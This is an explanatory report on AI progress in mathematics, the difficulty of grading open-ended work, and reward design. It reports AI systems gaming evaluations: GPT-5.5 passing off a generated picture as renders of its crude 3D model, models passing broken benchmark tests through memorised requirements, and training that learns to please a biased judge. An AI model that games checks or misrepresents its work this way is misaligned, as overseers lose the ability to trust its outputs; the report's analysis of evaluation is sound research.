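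Some fields also lack information that checking can't supply. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for scientific datasets. They observe that AI has begun to contribute new knowledge in fields where people can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data, such as parts of mathematics. They expect many of the remaining advances against disease to require more observations. For example, data on how patients respond to a new drug don't exist until someone collects them.

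A more surprising weakness of the law is that an exact checker may not be necessary. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, he was referring to judging long proofs during training when he said, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". A month later OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's olympiad, enough for gold. Google DeepMind also reached gold level in 2025. Both companies' models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

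The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked under contest conditions, without tools, and that former medallists graded its answers. OpenAI arranged the grading itself. Alexander Wei, who led the project, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem, and a colleague said the model had received very little olympiad-specific work. The company didn't explain how it rewarded the model during training. It may have trained the model on checkable tasks and found that the skill carried over to prose, or it may have found a useful reward that doesn't need an exact checker. Either would mean that training can work for a task that doesn't itself meet Wei's conditions.

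Verifier's law is best read as a tendency. A good checker makes progress much easier, but the model also has to succeed occasionally, and developers need enough problems of the right difficulty. Weakness in any one of these limits the benefit of the others, so even a perfect checker doesn't help a model that never succeeds. AI has done so well in mathematics because all three are now in place: Lean to check proofs, millions of machine-translated problems, and language models that start out with a lot of mathematical knowledge.

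### The record so far

By 2026, attention had moved from school contest problems, which have known answers, to unsolved problems. The table lists the main results up to late November 2026 and whether anyone has checked each one in Lean.

| Result | Date | Checked in Lean? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | AlphaProof's three solutions | 28 of 42 points, silver level |
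| Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No, ordinary language | Gold level, human graders |
| First Proof | February 2026 | No, OpenAI's attempts are a PDF | Attempted solutions published |
| Sphere packing in eight dimensions | Early 2026 | Yes | Lean version of a known human proof |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | No, a program checks final answers | 97.6% |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | About 42% of main results | 3 withdrawn, 14 revised |
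| Kakeya conjecture, all dimensions | 26 October 2026 | No Lean version reported | Manuscript public, experts reading it |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October 2026 | Yes | Expert verdict pending on 7 November |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October 2026 | Nothing public | Proof withheld |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November 2026 | Yes | No public expert review yet |

The entries measure different skills. First Proof is a set of research questions that mathematicians put to AI systems before publishing their own answers. Anthropic (2026) said in a February roundup that tests of AI will have to move on from solving problems to working out which problems to solve. The sphere-packing result required no discovery, because Maryna Viazovska had proved the theorem in 2016. Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to finish a Lean version that mathematicians had begun. The translation is impressive,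 and translating proofs with little effort matters because it lets Lean check mathematics that people have already written.

FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even a benchmark graded by a program can be unreliable. The Decoder adds that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and that this became known only after an OpenAI model had set a record on it.

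#### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, released results from a model that the public can't use. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the resulting papers into 372 families, each with a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims about famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

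If each family answers about one problem, OpenAI published results for roughly 9% of the problems it posed. This figure is only a rough guide, since the company left out whatever it judged too minor. The problems all came from one field in which Lean can check a proof, so differences in checkability can't explain much of why some problems led to published results and others didn't. Most of the open problems remained too hard, or at least didn't yield anything worth publishing.

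OpenAI says each result took an average of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for individuals. If the unsuccessful problems took just as long, the average was closer to 32 hours per family. That would still be very little computing for a problem that specialists had left open for decades.

It is less certain how much help the model had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

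Errors appeared within a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign, which is a good reason to trust the 42% of main results that have Lean versions more than the rest. Human readers sometimes accept wrong proofs, so a confident prose proof of a hard problem may well be wrong if its author produces thousands of attempts and only human reading filters them.

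A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Lean would still have accepted those proofs. Techno-Science notes that specialists still have to establish whether the results in the new manuscripts are novel. Even so, by the following October OpenAI had gone from retracting the Erdős claim to publishing hundreds of results, many with Lean code.

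#### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released each of them differently, which left outsiders with very different amounts to check.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Checking one combination is quick, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and 100 variables give about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but the hypothesis is that even the best method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. According to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), OpenAI's model found a disproof on 16 October and had a Lean version a day later. OpenAI also published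 an algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas faster than the hypothesis allows.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, lead the group examining the result. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, cautions that people still have to confirm what the formal statement says, and that the result does not give a practical shortcut for every hard problem. By 7 November Anthropic had published its own disproof, and experts had not yet ruled on either (*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, 2026). Two companies reaching the same unexpected conclusion is some evidence that it is right, but they may not have worked independently, since OpenAI had already made its proof public.

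The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a question about how little area a needle needs to turn around in. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions. The manuscripts of 6 October claimed a proof in four dimensions, and less than three weeks later OpenAI claimed one in every dimension. According to Infobae, OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a 1991 conjecture about how waves smooth out when averaged over time, and the Kakeya conjecture follows from it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the manuscript is publicly available on GitHub. It has no Lean version, so the claim depends on people reading and checking the proof.

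The third claim is the hardest for outsiders to assess because the proof has not been released. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics, and one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is to show that it exists in a rigorous sense and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claims to have proved only the existence part. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI has given it to five physicists, led by David Gross, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until the group reports, the claim deserves little weight as evidence of what AI can do.

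#### Late November

On 23 November, three days after the announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains it through the determinant and the permanent, two very similar formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, but nobody knows an efficient general method for the permanent, and the conjecture implies that none exists. Both proofs came with Lean code. Anthropic's code passed three independently written checkers, but no thorough review by human experts was public yet.

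The Lean-checked results, together with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, leave little doubt that AI can now prove theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades. The companies chose which successes to publish, so the record is far less informative about how often their models fail. That failure rate matters little when the goal is to prove a theorem, because one valid proof is enough.

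A day later OpenAI posted nine more papers. One claims to settle how fast a computer can multiply large square tables of numbers, a question open since 1969. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes an intermediate step that two readers, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, found in the paper. The step concerns deciding whether a list contains any duplicates. If it is right, it shows that the number of logic gates needed for this task grows faster than the list, which would be the first result of its kind since researchers took up the problem in the early 1970s.

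OpenAI hadn't presented the step as a discovery, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance. The paper's Lean code covers part of the main result but doesn't fully verify this step. Even complete Lean code wouldn't have marked the step as more important than any other lemma. Two specialists had to work through a long and difficult text to see that it might matter more than most of the theorems OpenAI had announced.

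## Why open-ended work is hard to score

A theorem stated in Lean is already a test. The statement is the goal, Mathlib is the starting point and Lean's kernel checks the proof. For most other work, somebody has to build the test, which needs a goal, a starting state, a success condition, a grader and a human baseline to compare the AI with. Building each part removes something that a person doing the job has to deal with.

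### Turning a job into a test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a price quote to a possible client.

To score open-ended work, somebody first has to write down the goal. On the job, a client may ask for something vague, and the manager learns what they need over several phone calls. GDPval's instructions contain all of this context from the start. To see how much that helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out things like where to find the data and how to approach the problem. The model they tested, GPT-5, did worse and struggled to work out what was missing.

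A benchmark task can start from a tidier state than real office work does. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the AI receives a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices for a quote, and has to look up some international standards online. The folder contains nothing irrelevant. An office worker, by contrast, has many files and several jobs open at once, and has to keep the company's policies in mind. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, imitates some of this mess by adding duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients.

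A grader can only score what is visible when the work is delivered. They can judge whether a sales quote is accurate and well presented, but not whether the client will buy anything or come back next year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real freelance projects, leaves out search engine optimisation, for example, because its results take time to appear. It also leaves out tutoring and project management, which depend on a client or a team.

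The grading method also limits which work a benchmark can include. The Remote Labor Index shows work to its graders in a web viewer, so it excludes back-end programming and any file format the viewer can't display. Of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, 43 were judged suitable, and the final 240 projects cover 23.

Finally, a human baseline requires a person to have finished the same task. The Remote Labor Index bought old projects from freelancers, for $41 on average, along with data on the time and cost of the original work. This is a good way to get realistic tasks, but it only works for jobs that end. A baseline for a year of shopkeeping would need a second, similar shop with a human manager.

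These steps remove vague goals, hidden information, slow results and other people, which are most of the differences between running a shop and proving a lemma. They leave a self-contained task that the AI attempts once. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 100% on their benchmark and still do worse than people at the work the benchmark leaves out. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores improve, but mainly for isolated tasks, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking.

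### The same code under two kinds of grading

Even in a well-defined task, a program may check only part of what matters. Software is a good place to measure this because a program and a person can both judge the same code. Programmers propose changes to a shared project as pull requests, and its maintainers either accept ("merge") them or ask for changes.

*Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares two ways of grading code changes. In algorithmic scoring, a program grades the work, usually by running unit tests that each check one behaviour of the code. In holistic scoring, a qualified person judges whether the project could use the work as it is.

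METR gave an agent 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

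The code still had some value. METR estimated that a passing submission needed 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. But the sample was tiny, the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison that used real maintainers. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 bugs and feature requests that open-source projects had already resolved. Four maintainers from three of the projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, the newest released in autumn 2025. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

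Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without it. The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code about as often as good human code.

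Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The rest had quality problems, such as bad style or disregard for the project's conventions. Simon Ritter, a software executive quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), thinks many of these quality complaints reflect the maintainer's opinion. Taste probably explains some of the gap, but METR also tried a looser standard, counting any change a maintainer rated at least about 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human changes met it, while the AI scores were still only about half of those from the automated tests.

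METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI. The automated scores seemed to rise faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but this difference mostly disappears when METR counts only the leading models, so the study doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

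### When the tests are wrong

METR counted any change that failed the automated tests as one a maintainer would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review failed changes for 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one of the problems. But earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had reported a much bigger fault on the hardest problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, even though three experts had vetted each one before the benchmark came out.

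The most common flaw was tests that required details missing from the instructions. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests require extra features. In one case, the instructions describe a single bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If an AI could not solve any of those honestly, the highest score it could honestly reach would be about 84%, and the top score was already 80.9%. The problems and their solutions are also public and had ended up in some models' training data, which gave those models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, the model recalled from the notes for a later release of the software an option that the instructions didn't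 mention.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%, and a mostly automated review put it at 27.4%.

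Models' scores on those tasks had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done this by guessing or remembering hidden requirements. Some tests also cover so little that an incomplete solution passes. A high score therefore doesn't show that the tests are sound.

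OpenAI blames much of this on where the tasks come from. Developers wrote the original pull requests for colleagues who had often discussed the problem at length, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. Wei's advice to prepare an answer key or tests in advance is sound in principle, but even a team of experts can get these wrong for ordinary software.

### Paid professional work

OpenAI concluded that grading by trained reviewers is expensive but increasingly necessary, citing GDPval as an example. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, both unlabeled, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

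Pairs of human expert graders agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6% of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, has since tested GPT-6 Astra on GDPval's tasks, but Brand and Burnham note that the firm's version uses an AI judge to rank models against one another. Its rankings therefore don't show how often models match a professional.

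Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how long it takes to check the AI's work, which makes it possible to estimate how much time the AI saves. Let H be the time an expert needs for a task, M the time the model needs, R the time the expert needs to review the model's work, and w the probability that the work is good enough. If the expert tries the model once and does the task herself when it fails, the expected time is:

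M + R + (1 − w)H

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, so it took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. If an expert tries the model first, reviews its work, and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes her only 1.12 times as fast as she would be without the model.

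She could instead keep asking until the work is good enough. If the attempts are independent, that takes 1/w attempts on average, for a total of (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes, which makes her 1.39 times as fast. If checking took no time, the total would fall to M/w, or under 12 minutes, and she would be 35 times as fast. That case is hypothetical, but it shows how much of the possible saving is lost to human review. None of these figures account for serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

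The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression from GDPval's 74%, which suggests that AI is close to replacing professionals. Its projects include animations, 3D models and floor plans, and took freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they switched to holistic scoring. Three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

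The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. The best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out, and two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work becomes more complex.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the increase came from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours per project instead of one, along with professional software and a second AI to criticise their drafts. Even so, the best score rose sixfold in less than a year on work that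 no program can grade.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the overall acceptance rate for earlier models matched the human graders' rate, then used the judge on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human graders accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

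An AI judge can share the weaknesses of the AI it grades. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't made from it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI agents are weak at using that kind of software.

### Research graded by the people who know the question

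Research is harder still to grade, because very few people know a new question well enough to judge an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that in most tests of AI research, an agent has to improve one preset measure, such as a model's training speed. An agent can do well on these tests without having to choose a hypothesis or decide what evidence would settle a question.

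Some developers submit AI-written papers to conferences as a test, but peer review is unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues took two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a certain kind of model expects. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

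The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The graders found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas after weak experiments. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then used the remaining days to argue that no approach of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the resulting paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

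An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Having a reviewer that rejected bad work wasn't enough here, because the agents didn't know how to produce anything better. It is also unclear whether the reviewer was any good, since one that rejects everything would have been right about both papers too.

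Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But they published the expert reviews so that others can check their conclusions. They also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test more of them.

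### Whether checking is easier than doing

Checking work is not always easier than doing it, so people can't always hand open-ended work to AI and simply inspect the results. Some figures do fit the common view that checking is easier. GDPval's reviewers needed about a quarter of the time that the tasks took, and the Remote Labor Index's graders spent 11 minutes on projects that had taken almost 29 hours.

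Checking a result can be harder than producing it. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. Similarly, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One reply is that clients can refuse work that is hard to check. A client can ask for the two primes along with their product, which makes checking quick. She can also send back a program that is too complicated to follow and ask for a simpler one. The supplier then has to provide evidence as well as a result, as in Lean, where the author has to supply the proof.

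Work is easier to check when a small amount of evidence can settle the question than when the requirement is that nothing has gone wrong anywhere. A programmer can usually confirm a reported security flaw quickly, but confirming that a program has no flaws means considering everything an attacker might try. A second AI could search for flaws, and people could confirm each one it finds. But once it stops finding them, nobody knows whether the program is secure or the second AI has missed something. A supplier that wants to hide a flaw will also put it where the checker is least likely to look.

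Everyday experience may also make work seem easier to check than it is, because people tend to buy work they can inspect. The figures from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may have the same effect, because both benchmarks exclude many tasks that are hard to grade.

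## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks improves performance on others. For example, a model could get better at running a shop without practising on one if some of what it learns from proofs is useful there. How long AI stays better at mathematics than at open-ended work depends largely on how strong transfer is. If it is strong, progress in theorem proving predicts progress in shopkeeping, and developers can keep training on tasks that are easy to check. If it is weak, they have to collect feedback separately in each open-ended field, and in shopkeeping one result can take a year.

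The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, but outsiders can't tell whether the skill carried over from checkable tasks or the AI companies trained their models on similar freelance work. Controlled experiments on small models give better evidence about the cause.

### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated two things that usually change together: the questions a model practises on and the way its answers are scored. They took Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained on large amounts of text but with little practice at answering requests, and trained several versions of it with the same algorithm, each on about 5,000 prompts.

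The prompts came from three pools. One held competition mathematics problems, and another held questions from the web, mostly on science and engineering, each with a reference answer. The third held chat requests with no single right answer, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project.

A program scored the math problems by comparing the final answer with the reference, and a small AI model did the same for the web questions. In other runs, a reward model trained on human preferences rated the whole response without a reference answer.

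The table shows the results on four benchmarks. MATH500 tests mathematics, and HumanEval tests writing short programs. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's responses to open-ended requests with responses from older GPT-4 models. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

| Practice prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
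|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, AI answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat practice improved mathematics performance almost as much as mathematics practice did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics practice raised the AlpacaEval score to 29.9, about half the score reached with chat practice. More checkable practice doesn't seem to close that gap, since General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

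The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 looks like substantial transfer, but much of it probably comes from learning to give a proper answer and stop. The starting model ran into the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard requests, and after mathematics practice it did so on only 3.2%. Yin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Mathematics practice raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat practice raised it to 35.1. (Its mathematics score rose by only 3.2 points, so there was also less new skill to carry over.)

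Two other experiments fit this explanation. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, started from a similar base model, and training it on mathematics raised its average score on open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 22.6. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, started from a model that already followed instructions, and training it on mathematics made its writing worse. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the trained model's stories over the original's only 40.9% of the time. When the model was trained to summarise documents instead, its stories won 59.1% of the time, and training on stories slightly improved its summaries. *From RLVR to RLSVR* used an unusual training method, so its result isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that skill carries over best between similar tasks.

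The transfer from chat to mathematics may also be less impressive than it looks. Yin and colleagues attribute the better mathematics scores to fewer reasoning errors, but they counted responses that broke down into repetition as reasoning errors, so some of the gain could come from less repetition. A thousand chat prompts were enough to produce most of the gain, so the training probably brought out mathematical skill that the model already had.

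### From conversation to running an operation

Chat and shopkeeping both lack an answer key, but in most other ways answering a chat request is more like proving a lemma than running a shop. The model gives one response, a reward model scores it almost immediately, and a bad response has no consequences. Yin and colleagues left long agent tasks to future work, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about operational work.

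If mathematics practice hardly improves conversation in a model that can already converse, there is little reason to expect it to teach a model when to reorder candles for a shop. This makes strong transfer from mathematics to operations look less likely. But the models tested were tiny by 2026 standards and trained for only a few hours. A much larger model that practises on millions of varied problems might learn habits that help almost anywhere, such as making a plan or rechecking its own work. Better arithmetic and coding should also help directly with the checkable parts of shopkeeping, such as working out margins.

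Chat practice worked best for chat, which suggests training shop agents on shopkeeping. But getting enough feedback would be difficult. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs scored 61,440 responses (60 batches of 1,024) in about three hours. Renting that many shops for a year at the San Francisco shop's rate would cost about $5.5 billion. Simulated shops would be far cheaper, but their customers would behave only as realistically as developers could make them. Developers therefore need ways to score open-ended work long before its real results are known.

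### Rewards without an exact checker

#### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of things that a good response should do. For an email about a late refund, the list might include giving the amount and explaining the delay. A language model scores each response against the list, and the scores become the reward. Nobody has to rate individual responses, and the rubric can change with the task.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, rubrics marked by GPT-4o-mini raised the base model's average score on open-ended tasks from 9.6 to 28.3. An ordinary reward model raised it to 28.8, so the rubrics had no advantage on those tasks.

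How well rubric training works depends partly on which model does the marking. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with rubric training on a set of story prompts. Their model won 59.3% of comparisons against a model trained with Qwen3.5-27B as the marker, but 48.9% against one trained with GPT-4o as the marker. Using GPT-4o added about $900 to the cost of training, compared with $200 for Qwen.

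Mazeika and colleagues abandoned checklists for the Remote Labor Index because even a perfect grader can reward only what is in the rubric.

#### Reference answers as chains of key points

Jiang and colleagues turn good example answers into something a program can check. A language model reads an example, lists the key points that an answer must cover, and picks out a few short keywords for each. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the model's response and gives each key point a score:

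score = longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both texts / number of keywords in whichever text has more

Suppose a customer asks how to return a lamp, and the example answer has the keywords "receipt", "30 days" and "refund", in that order. A response that mentions "refund", then "receipt", then "30 days" has two of the three keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/3. A response that lists all three twice has them in order but contains six keywords, so it scores 3/6. The program averages the scores over all key points and uses the best match among three example answers. Short programs, also written by a language model, check style, such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

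The method raised the average open-ended score from 9.6 to 31.1. Training the same model to imitate example answers word by word raised it to 30.5 but used ten times as much data. The scoring adds less than 1% to training time.

The main weakness is that the program checks words and not claims. "Even with a receipt, within 30 days, we never give a refund" would score 3/3 for content, though it contradicts the right answer. A response better than the examples would lose marks if it used different words. The method also needs good example answers, which are easy to produce for a customer's question but don't exist for a year of managing a shop.

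#### Games with a hidden answer

Wang and colleagues rebuilt open-ended tasks as a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model each summarize the same report, but one copy, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text hidden. Each copy then reads all five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote. The program that runs the game chose the spy, so it can check every vote exactly.

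The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. Let s be the number of votes for the spy, v the number for a particular ordinary player, and a the average for the four ordinary players. If the game's two adjustable weights are both 1, the rewards are:

spy: −(s − a)

ordinary player: (s − a)/4 − (v − a)

Suppose the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two and the others get none. Then a = 0.5, and the spy's reward is −2.5. The ordinary player with two votes gets 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three each get 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125. The rewards add up to zero, so a player can gain only by looking less suspicious than the others. Because the spy starts at a disadvantage, the training then compares each reward with the usual reward for that role.

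The game also works for stories, with part of the prompt hidden. Ten doctoral students read stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They ranked the trained model's story above the original model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other.

The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but only the voters' rewards come from an exact check. The writers' rewards depend on the opinions of other copies of the model. Those opinions carried some information about writing quality, since players who received more votes also tended to rank lower when GPT-4o judged their writing. But voters were trying to identify who was missing information, and a writer with the full prompt can still produce a dull story.

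A developer could build a similar game for shops by hiding last month's sales from one of five simulated managers. The game would teach the managers to write plans that reflect the sales records, but it wouldn't show whether the plans would make money.

### Learning to please the judge

In training, an inexact judge's mistakes do the same harm as a noisy checker's, and some are very easy to exploit. Suppose a judge slightly favours long answers. A model can add a paragraph at any time but may find a real improvement only once in a hundred attempts, so training will quickly make its answers longer, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive the judge.

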